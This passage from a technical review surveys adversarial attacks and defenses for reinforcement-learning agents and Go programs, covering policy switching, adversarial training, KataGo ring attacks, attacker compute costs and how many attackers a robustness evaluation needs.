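There is little evidence from adaptive attacks on whether combining or switching between policies helps. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, studied switching policies when an attack is suspected. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, rotated policies to escape a radio jammer. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, let an agent learn between episodes which of its policies to use. None of the three papers describes a test against an attacker who knew the policies and could infer from the agent's actions which one was active.

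| Study | Did the attacker know about the several policies? | Could it react to the policy in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Havens and colleagues | No | No, it added noise on a fixed schedule |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, it kept learning from the victims' data rate |
| Liu and colleagues | Probably, but the paper doesn't say so outright | Only as far as the current state gives the policy away |

### Switching when rewards disappoint

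The agent of Havens and colleagues has one policy for normal operation and one for periods of attack. A master agent chooses between them using the advantage, which is the difference between the outcome of a step and what the policy's value estimate had predicted:

$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

A strongly negative advantage suggests that something has tampered with the observations. The agent keeps learning throughout, and the main aim is to stop the attacks from corrupting the normal policy.

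The attacker drew its perturbations from a uniform distribution, either centered on the true reading or shifted to one side. It typically attacked for 5,000 steps and then stopped for 10,000. Havens and colleagues state that the attacker did not optimize the perturbation against the agent. In their main comparison, the master was an oracle that knew when the attacks took place. When long periods with and without attacks alternated, the agent with two policies kept 99% of its normal return in tests without an attack, while an agent with one policy kept 47%. This shows that separate policies prevent one kind of experience from spoiling the other, though here the agent had perfect detection. In a further experiment, a master that learned from the advantage alone chose the right policy most of the time while balancing a pendulum.

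They argue that this master would be hard to fool, because the attacker would have to keep showing states that look as bad as the rewards the agent receives. They didn't test the claim, and a short calculation supports it only for long attacks. Suppose a robot normally earns 5 points per step and γ is 0.99, so a normal state has a value of 500. An attack reduces the reward to 1, and the advantage drops to −4. The attacker can bring the advantage back to zero by making the next observation look slightly better than normal, with a value of 504. The required value then grows to 542 after ten steps and 761 after fifty. A small budget would probably not be enough for a long attack, but a ten-step attack may make a robot fall.

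### Rotating policies against a jammer

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the victims are two radio links that choose among four channels and are rewarded for their total data rate. The jammer is a DQN agent that blocks two channels at a time. It attacks the environment rather than the victims' observations, and it learns by eavesdropping on the data rate, without access to the victims' networks. It reduced that rate from 8.4 to below 1.5.

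Retraining alone failed during the attack because the victims eventually learned to stop transmitting. Wang and colleagues therefore saved 72 versions of the policy during retraining and picked the eight with the least similar sequences of channel choices. They had used two orthogonal policies in earlier work, but orthogonality doesn't guarantee that either policy finds a good free channel. The links loaded the eight versions in a fixed order, each for 90,000 time slots, and continued to train each one while it was active. The average data rate recovered to more than 5.

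This jammer could adapt, which makes the test stronger than one with scheduled noise. But the rate was higher than under a jammer that picks channels at random, so the learned jammer had become less effective than random jamming. Its first training took only 20,000 slots, less than a quarter of the time that each version stayed active. After that training, however, it explored with a probability of only 10%, whereas at the start it had explored all the time. It may therefore have been stuck with a strategy that suited an earlier version.

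A jammer that knew about the rotation could have trained a separate strategy for each of the eight versions. Because the order was fixed, it could have predicted every later version after recognizing one. Such a jammer could learn everything about the defense except what the links learn as they continue to train.

### Learning which policy to use

Liu and colleagues build the set of policies during training. They look for non-dominated policies, meaning those for which no mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Each new policy is the one that most improves on the existing set against some attacker. The main experiments used five policies.

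At the start of every test episode, the agent draws a policy according to its current weights. After the episode it raises the weights of policies that have earned high returns. Policies with low weights rarely get a turn, so the agent divides each return by the probability of having chosen that policy. A return of 3,000 from a policy with a weight of 0.2 counts as 15,000. For episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return over *T* episodes falls short of the best single policy in the set by at most

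$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

With five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the highest possible return. The guarantee is relative to the best of the five policies, so if an attacker defeats all of them, the agent can match the best one and still earn almost nothing.

An attacker who knows about the adaptation has to lower the return of whichever policy the agent will settle on:

$$\min_\nu\;\max_\omega\;\sum_k\omega_k\,J(\pi_k,\nu)$$

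where *J*(π<sub>k</sub>, ν) is the expected return of policy *k* under attacker ν. In the example with A and B, an attacker who always sends X achieves nothing, since the agent learns to use B. Always sending Y costs the agent 6 in the long run. An attacker who identifies the policy in each episode, and also has Z available, costs it 10.

Liu and colleagues give this objective and describe how to optimize it with SA-RL or PA-AD, but don't say whether the attackers in their main results used it. They trained 108 attackers with different settings and reported the strongest. In the table, WocaR-PPO is a single policy that Liang and co-authors trained against an estimate of its worst case. The middle column shows the same adaptation rule applied to WocaR-PPO and two older robust policies.

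| Robot | WocaR-PPO, no attack | WocaR-PPO, PA-AD | Three older policies with adaptation, PA-AD | Liu and colleagues' set, no attack | Liu and colleagues' set, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,579 | 2,627 | 3,652 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 | 2,722 | 3,158 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 4,328 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 3,246 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

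Adaptation among the older policies added 1% to 3% on three robots and 16% on Walker2d, so most of the improvement seems to come from better policies rather than from choosing between them. On Walker2d, the new set is also far ahead when nobody attacks. Liu and colleagues suspect that older training methods often get stuck. Their results are consistent with this, since the best of 21 WocaR-PPO runs did better under PA-AD than the best of their own runs on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Their appendix gives their method's typical results on Walker2d and Ant as 4,239 and 4,273, while the main results give 5,803 and 4,312. The appendix figures are identical to the best WocaR-PPO results in the same table, so they look like copying errors, but they leave some doubt about the largest gain.

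Liu and colleagues also tested attackers that switched PA-AD on and off, either periodically or at random, regardless of what the agent did. The agent earned more than its competitors on average. An attacker who tracked the weights could instead wait until the agent relied on B for 90% of its episodes and then send Z, for an expected loss of 9. The agent would need time to shift its weights back, since in the experiments it took up to 800 episodes to settle on the best policy.

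The formal attacker in the paper chooses each perturbation from the current state and a random seed, without a record of the agent's past actions. The state may still reveal which policy is running, for example if one walks with a longer stride. The paper used recurrent networks for the Ant and HalfCheetah agents but doesn't specify whether the attackers had them too. A direct test would train a recurrent attacker against all five policies, with one drawn at random each episode and hidden from the attacker, and compare it with an attacker who knows the draw from the start. If the two do equal damage, the random draw gives no protection.

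## Do adversarially trained agents withstand an attacker trained afterwards?

Unlike a filter or a detector, adversarial training adds no component to the agent. It was the only kind of classifier defense re-examined by Athalye and colleagues whose claims held up. A classifier can train against nearly the strongest attack it will face, because PGD takes only a few dozen steps. But training even a rough approximation of an agent's strongest attacker can take millions of simulated steps, and that attacker is out of date once the policy changes. So in practice, an agent trains against one attacker or a short series of them.

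Let *J*(π, ν) be the return of policy π under attacker ν. The defender wants a policy that does well under whichever attacker harms it most, but training against one fixed attacker ν<sub>0</sub> solves an easier problem:

$$\text{wanted: }\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)\qquad\qquad\text{solved: }\max_\pi J(\pi,\nu_0)$$

Suppose a walking robot can learn four gaits and an attacker can learn three attacks, with these returns:

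| Gait | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | 400 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Short strides | 2,500 | 400 | 2,500 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Wide stance | 2,500 | 2,500 | 400 | 1,800 | 400 |
| Low crouch | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The robot starts with long strides, and the attacker learns X. Training under X moves the robot to short strides, and the designer reports a return of 2,500 under attack. An attacker trained afterwards learns Y, and the return falls to 400. If the two sides keep taking turns, the robot can switch among the three upright gaits forever. Training under all three attacks in equal shares doesn't lead to the crouch either, because each upright gait has a higher average return than the crouch, which a designer would choose only when optimizing for the worst case.

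### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this on games between two simulated humanoid robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacker controls the blocker and can't alter the runner's readings directly. But the runner observes the positions of the blocker's joints, so the attacker can influence those readings by moving the blocker. The physics of the simulated body, rather than a budget ε, limits what the attacker can do.

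As in SA-RL, the attacker trained with PPO against a fixed victim. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps against older versions of its opponent, and the attacker trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker never learned to stand up and instead lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without contact. The attacker won 87% of the games, compared with 48% for a normal blocker. A runner that couldn't observe the blocker's position won 99% of its games against the attacker, so the attack worked through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of their games, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the runner fall.

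Gleave and colleagues then trained two copies of the runner further, one against only the attacker and the other against either the attacker or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. The attacker's win rate fell to around 10% against both. The copy trained against only the attacker lost its ability to play against normal blockers. The copy trained against mixed opponents also got worse, losing 57% of its games to the normal blocker, up from 48%.

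The researchers then ran the original attack method again on each of the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the old one had, using a different tactic of lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner, so this weakness existed before retraining, and the first attacker had exploited a different one.

Gleave and colleagues consider this a partial success because the new attackers had to make contact with the runner instead of confusing it from a distance. They suggest that many rounds of training against a growing pool of opponents might protect an agent more broadly. They tested the defense in one game for one round, so their experiment can't show whether more rounds would help.

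### Three defenses in Go

Go is a good test because the programs are far stronger than any human and the attacker can only make legal moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search, and it plays at a superhuman level from about 64 search steps, or "visits", per move.

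*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the attack. The attacker lets KataGo build a closed ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo with 4,096 visits, but otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

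The attacker trains by playing against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own moves. Before each move, it runs the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, but it has no access to the weights or gradients. The victim starts with very few visits. Once the attacker wins often enough, usually 75% of its games, the victim's visits are increased, typically by doubling. Tseng and colleagues repeated this training after each defense.

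From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-made positions modeled on the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the original attacker then won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended network, the same attacker won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

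Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions. Against the one from December 2023, which had a year of this training, one new attacker won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits with another ring. A second attacker, which started from an early version that had not yet learned about rings, won 91% of its games at 512 visits with an unrelated "gift" trick. It sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture.

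In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training data. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker against the May version. The new attacker won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, mostly by building a larger ring.

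Tseng and colleagues also tried the repeated training that Gleave and colleagues had proposed, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker. In each of nine rounds, the victim trained until it could beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. A copy of the attacker then trained against the improved victim.

The victims quickly learned to beat the attacker they had trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. They also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, because the training data still included those games. But the ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Every attacker in the series used a ring, but the rings differed in size, location or the stones inside them. A human who can beat one of these attackers can almost certainly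 beat them all, but the network had to learn each variation separately.

The final victim also became a weaker Go player. With 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games. The runner in You Shall Not Pass similarly became worse at its game.

The ninth attacker had trained through all the earlier rounds, which a real attacker couldn't do, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the final victim alone. One started from the early version without a ring strategy and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. The other started from the original attacker, learned to pass on its first few moves, and won 91%. But at 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%.

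KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods and so might judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part, to about top human strength. The original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the new player at 512 visits without any retraining, and 78% at 65,536 visits after further training. The weakness therefore does not depend on convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and rarely meets positions that such copies would avoid.

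These results describe networks from 2022 to May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger networks that May, which Tseng and colleagues did not test.

### Alternating training against false observations

The attackers in the other experiments can only indirectly move the victim's body or the pieces on a board. Attackers that alter observations have far more options at every step, and researchers have developed several training methods to defend against them.

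Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which alternates between training an SA-RL attacker against the frozen agent and training the agent against the frozen attacker. They claimed state-of-the-art returns under strong attacks on simulated robots, especially when they combined ATLA with smoothing, which penalizes the policy if small changes in its input change its actions. Sun and colleagues' PA-ATLA replaces the SA-RL attacker with PA-AD.

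Sun and colleagues noted that an adversarially trained agent may adapt to the kind of attacker it was trained against. ATLA agents did better under SA-RL attacks, and PA-ATLA agents did better under PA-AD attacks. The gap was much larger under PA-AD, so they concluded that PA-ATLA is the more robust method overall. Each agent's robustness still depended partly on the attacker used to test it, even though both attackers had the same budget and goal.

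### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Alternating training also roughly doubles the number of simulated steps, because the attacker needs its own. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed worst-case-aware training, or WocaR, which uses no attacker at all. It trains an additional critic that estimates the return if an attacker does as much harm as possible from the next step on. For a step from state *s* to *s*′ with reward *r*, the critic's target is

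$$y = r+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',\hat a)$$

*A*<sub>adv</sub>(*s*′) is the set of actions that an attacker could cause in *s*′ with a false observation within the budget. In the example with four actions, this critic would assign −40 to *a*4 instead of 8. The agent then learns to prefer actions with high values under both critics. It also trains for smoothness, mainly in states where the best and worst actions have very different values, such as when the ball is close to the paddle in Pong.

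In theory, the target leads to the exact worst case, but nobody can compute *A*<sub>adv</sub> exactly for a large network. Liang and colleagues instead use a method that bounds the network's output over all allowed inputs. The resulting set includes every action the attacker can cause and some that it can't, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. This error would be safe if the critic were exact, but the critic is a neural network trained on a limited sample of states. Liang and colleagues show that its estimates follow the same trend as the returns under PA-AD, but they don't show that the estimates are reliable lower limits. WocaR therefore needs testing with real attackers as much as ATLA does.

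Liang and colleagues tested their defense with action-difference, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD attacks. On Walker2d, they reported that its return under the strongest attack was about 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, and that it needed about half the training steps and half the running time. They also argued that the defense is more general because the agent never adapts to a particular attacker. Their Walker2d agent learned to lower its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, and they consider the hopping a possible sign of overfitting.

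### An attacker that explores

SA-RL explores only by adding random noise to its own outputs, so it can miss attacks that pay off late. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, added a bonus for exploration and called the result IMAP, for intrinsically motivated adversarial policy. The attacker maximizes

$$J_{\text{attack}}+\tau\,J_{\text{explore}}$$

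where τ sets the weight of the bonus. IMAP has four versions, which reward the attacker for

- reaching many different states,
- reaching states that its earlier versions rarely reached,
- luring the victim toward states in which it is likely to fail, or
- behaving differently from its earlier versions.

An optional rule lowers τ when the attack itself gets weaker, so that exploration doesn't distract the attacker from its goal.

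Zheng and colleagues attacked published agents with SA-RL and IMAP, using the same budgets for both. The table's last column gives the lowest return under any of the four versions of IMAP.

| Robot | Training | No attack | SA-RL | Strongest IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 2,559 | 875 | 639 |
| Hopper | ATLA with smoothing | 3,291 | 1,585 | 1,536 |
| Hopper | WocaR | 3,616 | 1,850 | 1,646 |
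| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,138 | 1,163 | 991 |
| Walker2d | ATLA with smoothing | 3,842 | 3,508 | 2,868 |
| Walker2d | WocaR | 4,156 | 2,871 | 2,740 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 5,417 | 1,696 | 1,711 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA with smoothing | 6,157 | 4,170 | 4,202 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 |
| Ant | ATLA | 4,894 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | ATLA with smoothing | 5,359 | 3,125 | 2,611 |

Plain ATLA agents had trained against SA-RL attackers, but a new attacker trained with SA-RL still removed about two thirds of their return on three robots and all of it on Ant. Undefended agents earned 1,253 on Walker2d and 351 on Ant under the same attack, so ATLA alone gave no protection on these two robots. The version that adds smoothing and a recurrent network did much better, though it may look somewhat too strong here because Zheng and colleagues describe an attacker without memory.

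According to the paper's abstract, IMAP lowered the return of WocaR agents by 34% to 54% on four tasks, but the paper reports WocaR results for only three. SA-RL alone achieved most of this reduction, lowering the return by 49% on Hopper, 31% on Walker2d and 29% on HalfCheetah, compared with 54%, 34% and 38% for IMAP. On Walker2d, the difference between the two attacks is small compared with the variation between episodes.

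The comparison also favors IMAP, since it compares the best of four IMAP attackers with a single SA-RL attacker. The strongest IMAP version for each agent did more damage than SA-RL in 15 of 22 cases. The version that did best on average, which seeks out rarely reached states, beat SA-RL in 13. Better exploration therefore helps moderately. A different version did the most damage to each of the three WocaR agents, so testing with only one version would have missed some weaknesses.

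Both attacks could be stronger still. Zheng and colleagues assumed that an attacker doesn't know the victim's reward, so they gave both attackers a simple signal of whether the victim was succeeding. An attacker with this signal gains little by making a robot run backward once it has stopped. In their tests, SA-RL left the undefended Ant agent with 351 points, while the original SA-RL, which used the true rewards, had reduced an agent with the same clean return to −872.

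Even so, these attackers did more damage to WocaR on Hopper than PA-AD, which Liang and colleagues call the strongest existing attack. The table lists a return of 1,850 for WocaR under SA-RL, while Liu and colleagues report 2,579 under PA-AD for a WocaR agent with the same clean return. The attack that works best on undefended agents isn't necessarily the best one against a particular defense. Zheng and colleagues did not attack PA-ATLA agents.

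### Does repeated training make attacks expensive?

Defenders can reply that no defense stops every attack, and that adversarial training is worthwhile if it makes the next attack take more computation. The Go experiments can test this because Tseng and colleagues recorded the computation in days on one V100 graphics processor. Most new attackers continued the training of an older one, so the table lists the new training separately from the total.

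| Victim | Attacker | New training (GPU-days) | Total (GPU-days) | Win rate, with the victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defense | original ring attacker | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift attacker | 1,697 | 1,861 | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attacker | 1,098 | 4,476 | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 293 | 3,671 | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
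| After nine rounds | ninth attacker | 1,005 | 7,337 | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | trained from the early version | 1,237 | 1,401 | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | passes at the start | 211 | 2,434 | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | ring attacker | 409 | 2,632 | 78% (65,536) |

The reply is partly right. In the first two rounds of repeated training, the attacker needed 238 and 439 GPU-days to reach a victim with 1,024 visits. In the ninth round, it needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach one with 512. Only one attacker beat the final victim at 4,096 visits or more. Including the earlier training it built on, it used over three times as much compute as the original attacker and won far fewer games. Some of the increase comes from mistakes, though. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a poor choice of starting opponents wasted 420 GPU-days in the fourth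 round.

Adversarial training did not always increase the compute needed for a successful attack. At 256 visits, the attacker that started from the early version won over 60% of its games against the final victim after 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original attacker needed to beat the undefended network. The successful attack on KataGo's own adversarial training that used the least compute took 293 GPU-days, because it continued from an existing attacker. Once somebody publishes an attacker, training the next one takes much less compute.

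Tseng and colleagues express the attacker's computation as a share of the victim's. The ninth attacker, for example, used 26% of the computation behind the final victim. That share looks small because the victim's total includes the 21,681 GPU-days KataGo spent learning to play Go. In the nine rounds alone, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent retraining the victim to stop known attacks.

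This doesn't put the defender ahead, however. Someone has to find each attack before the victim can train against it, so the defender also used 4,109 GPU-days on the attackers of the first eight rounds. A new attacker needs only one attack that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues therefore argue that defenders need ways to find varied attacks with much less compute, or a training method that discovers such weaknesses by itself.

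For robots, there are fewer figures on training compute, and they show a smaller advantage for the defender. Gleave and colleagues used the same training procedure for the attackers and the retrained runners, so each side needed about the same compute per round. Training a new attacker takes eight hours on four processor cores, and even ten times that would deter few people.

### When an attacker stops improving

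An attacker's win rate often levels off, but this plateau does not establish the victim's true robustness. Tseng and colleagues define a policy's *training-compute robustness* as the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats it at a given rate, using any training method and no more computation per move than the victim. A successful attack sets an upper limit on this number, but a failed one doesn't set a lower limit, because another training method might succeed with the same computation or less.

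When attackers stopped improving in the Go experiments, the cause was often their training rather than the victim's robustness. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the attackers did poorly against victims with more than a few visits, and those victims seemed to be the most robust of the series. The ninth attacker later beat all of them, even at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from the victim's own network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, even though the victim was the undefended network that the original attacker had beaten 97% of the time.

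Whether an attacker succeeds can depend on its starting point and the order of its opponents. In the fourth round, the attacker won 3% of its games when it moved straight to a victim with 64 visits, and did not improve. It made progress only after Tseng and colleagues restarted it against the same victim with 4 visits. The gift attacker's win rate collapsed when they raised its opponent from 128 to 256 visits too early, and recovered after they reversed the change.

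Results on simulated robots are similar. In a version of Walker2d where the victim is rewarded for crossing a distant line, Zheng and colleagues trained an SA-RL attacker for 5 million steps and lowered the victim's average score only from 0.95 to 0.85. The version of IMAP that lures the victim toward failure lowered it to −0.04 after half a million steps. On a similar HalfCheetah task, that version did not lower the score, but the version that seeks out rarely reached states lowered it from 0.98 to 0.04. In You Shall Not Pass, IMAP won 84% of the games. Gleave and colleagues' method won 60% when Zheng and colleagues ran it, but Gleave and colleagues had reported 87% for the best of their five runs, so the training run may matter as much as the method.

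A plateau shows that training with one recipe, one starting point and one amount of computation produced no better attacker. This is useful to a defender whose likely attackers have similar means, and it is stronger evidence if the same recipe can break an undefended agent. But it can't replace further attempts. At 4,096 visits, two of the three attackers trained against the final Go victim leveled off at win rates of 4% and 5%, while the ninth attacker won 59%. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the first two, they would have reported a victim that wins at least 95% of its games under attack.

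## How many attackers must be tried before a robustness score can be trusted?

If an attacker stops improving, an evaluator can train another with different hyperparameters, such as how fast its networks learn and how much it explores. A poor choice of hyperparameters can make a strong attack look weak. In earlier evaluations, Zhang and colleagues trained only 100 to 200 attackers per agent, and Liu and colleagues trained only 108. Adding attackers can reduce an agent's lowest return but never raise it, so an agent that faced 30 attackers has had an easier test than one that faced 2,000.

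Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, compared with the 30 to about 200 that they counted in earlier work. They attacked agents from six training methods on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Three of the methods were ATLA and PA-ATLA, which train against learned attackers, and WocaR, which trains a worst-case critic. The other three work as follows:

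- SA-Reg is the smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced.
- Radial trains the policy on a pessimistic loss, which gives good actions the lowest probability an attacker could cause and bad actions the highest.
- Advis, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, uses the same probabilities to estimate the return under attack from ordinary training episodes. If an attacker could make each of three recorded actions half as likely, the episode counts for only an eighth of its normal weight.

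### Do strong settings carry over?

The attackers came from a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. For Robust Sarsa, six learning rates, six weights for the smoothness of the critic and four update speeds give 144 settings. The grids for SA-RL and PA-AD have 200 and 432, for a total of 776. Each setting has three random seeds, but Andam and colleagues don't specify whether the seeds belong to the attackers or to three copies of each agent. If they belong to the copies, each copy faced 776 attackers.

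To find out whether strong settings carry over from one defense to another, they ran the same 432 PA-AD settings against six defenses. They listed the strongest 5% for each defense, about 22 settings, and compared the lists using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The similarity of two lists is the number of settings on both divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40 = 0.1, and identical lists have a similarity of 1. Two random lists would share about one setting, for a similarity of 0.03. Andam and colleagues found low similarities and concluded that evaluators have to tune attackers against each defense separately. An evaluator who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses the settings on another would then overstate the second agent's robustness.

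The conclusion is plausible, but the overlap between lists is weak evidence for it. A setting that ranks 10th against one defense and 30th against another drops off the second list, even if it does almost as much damage as the settings above it. Training also involves chance, so two lists made for the same agent might differ too, and Andam and colleagues don't report that comparison. A more direct test would use the best setting against one defense to train an attacker against another, then measure how much higher the agent's return is than the lowest return found against that second defense.

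The paper also describes PA-AD inconsistently. The main text gives the usual attack, but the appendix formula for the new code leaves out the director's choice and only pushes the victim's action as far as possible from its normal one. The formula is probably a misprint, but if the code followed it, all 432 settings would produce nearly the same attack, and their ranking would mostly be noise.

The differences between the three types of attack are more convincing. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) used the same grids and broke down the resources they required. The last column of the table shows how often each type produced the lowest return, out of 18 combinations of method and robot.

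| Attack | Settings | Attackers per agent | CPU-hours per agent | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 | 10 of 18 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 | 7 of 18 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 | 1 of 18 |

PA-AD used two thirds of the computation but was the strongest attack only once, though Sun and colleagues had found it the strongest on most undefended robots. Robust Sarsa took the least time and was the strongest most often, sometimes by only a few points.

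The PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d shows how much the type of attack can matter. The strongest of 600 SA-RL attackers left it with a return of 4,701, and the strongest of 1,296 PA-AD attackers left it with 3,736. Robust Sarsa reduced the return to 1,624, less than half of the PA-AD result. Robust Sarsa is a one-step attack, which an optimal SA-RL or PA-AD attacker would at least match, so none of the 1,896 trained attackers was optimal. A larger grid for those two attacks might not have helped.

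### Clean return and worst return

The next table shows the return without an attack next to the lowest return under any attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, clean | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
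| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

On HalfCheetah, the ranking by worst return is almost the reverse of the ranking by clean return. WocaR has the highest clean return and the only negative return under attack, while SA-Reg's clean return is 763 points lower but it keeps 77% of that under attack. Both columns are needed to judge a defense, because Radial lost only 26 points on HalfCheetah but had the lowest clean return, and Advis leads on Hopper but has a clean return at least 500 points below every other method's. The table has no undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much any defense helped.

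Andam and colleagues tested each method alone to isolate its contribution, so they left out the smoothness penalty that is part of the published WocaR. The return of −89 for this version therefore does not refute the published method. In the companion paper, they added SA-Reg to WocaR and Radial and ran the same 2,328 attackers. The table shows the worst returns.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
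|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| Radial alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| Advis alone | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

The low scores of WocaR therefore come mostly from the missing penalty, not from the large number of attackers. Zheng and colleagues had attacked a published WocaR agent for HalfCheetah and found a lowest return of 3,734, much closer to the combined version's return. When every method ran alone, Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots, but both combinations beat it on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so it leads only on Hopper.

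Both papers propose new methods, so their authors had a reason to want the older ones to do badly. They searched for good training settings for every method, but nobody else appears to have repeated the test. The main test covers three robots with short lists of sensor readings. A smaller test covers a fourth robot, and neither includes games with image inputs. Advis's lead also shrinks with a larger budget. On Hopper, Advis led SA-Reg by 250 points under Robust Sarsa at a budget of 0.075, but by only 37 at 0.1, with standard deviations of about 500.

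### Errors that spread through shared code

Andam and colleagues rewrote all the methods in a new library, advrl, because most earlier implementations build on one another. In the process, they found an error in the original SA-Reg code that the later implementations had inherited.

During training, SA-Reg runs the same search for each observation as the action-difference attack, so it also needs random noise to start. The code multiplied this noise by the step size one extra time. With a budget of 0.05 and ten steps, the step size is 0.005, so the noise would be 200 times too small. The problem was worst at the start of training, when the budget grows gradually from zero. The search then barely moved, so the penalty was close to zero.

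The rewriting also revealed differences between published methods and their code. WocaR's code left out the weights meant to focus the smoothness penalty on critical states. It also used a perturbation of 0.01 for every robot, while tests on HalfCheetah use a budget of 0.15. Radial's code minimized a different loss from the one in its paper.

In the companion paper, Andam and colleagues corrected a small mistake in the constant of the theorem behind the action-difference attack. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000, so the bound is about as loose as before.

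These errors make it harder to compare scores across papers. Two agents with the same name may come from different code, so a gap between their scores may not be due to the attackers. An evaluator testing a published claim should attack the published agent if its weights are available, because attacking a reimplementation tests the idea rather than the agent whose score was published.

### Minimum, mean and CVaR

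With thousands of attackers, each agent has thousands of scores, and the choice of summary can decide which agent wins. The minimum is the return under the strongest attacker. The mean and median describe a typical attacker. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between them: it is the average return over the worst chosen fraction α of attackers. If *R*<sub>(1)</sub> ≤ *R*<sub>(2)</sub> ≤ … are the returns under *n* attackers in ascending order and *k* = α*n*, then

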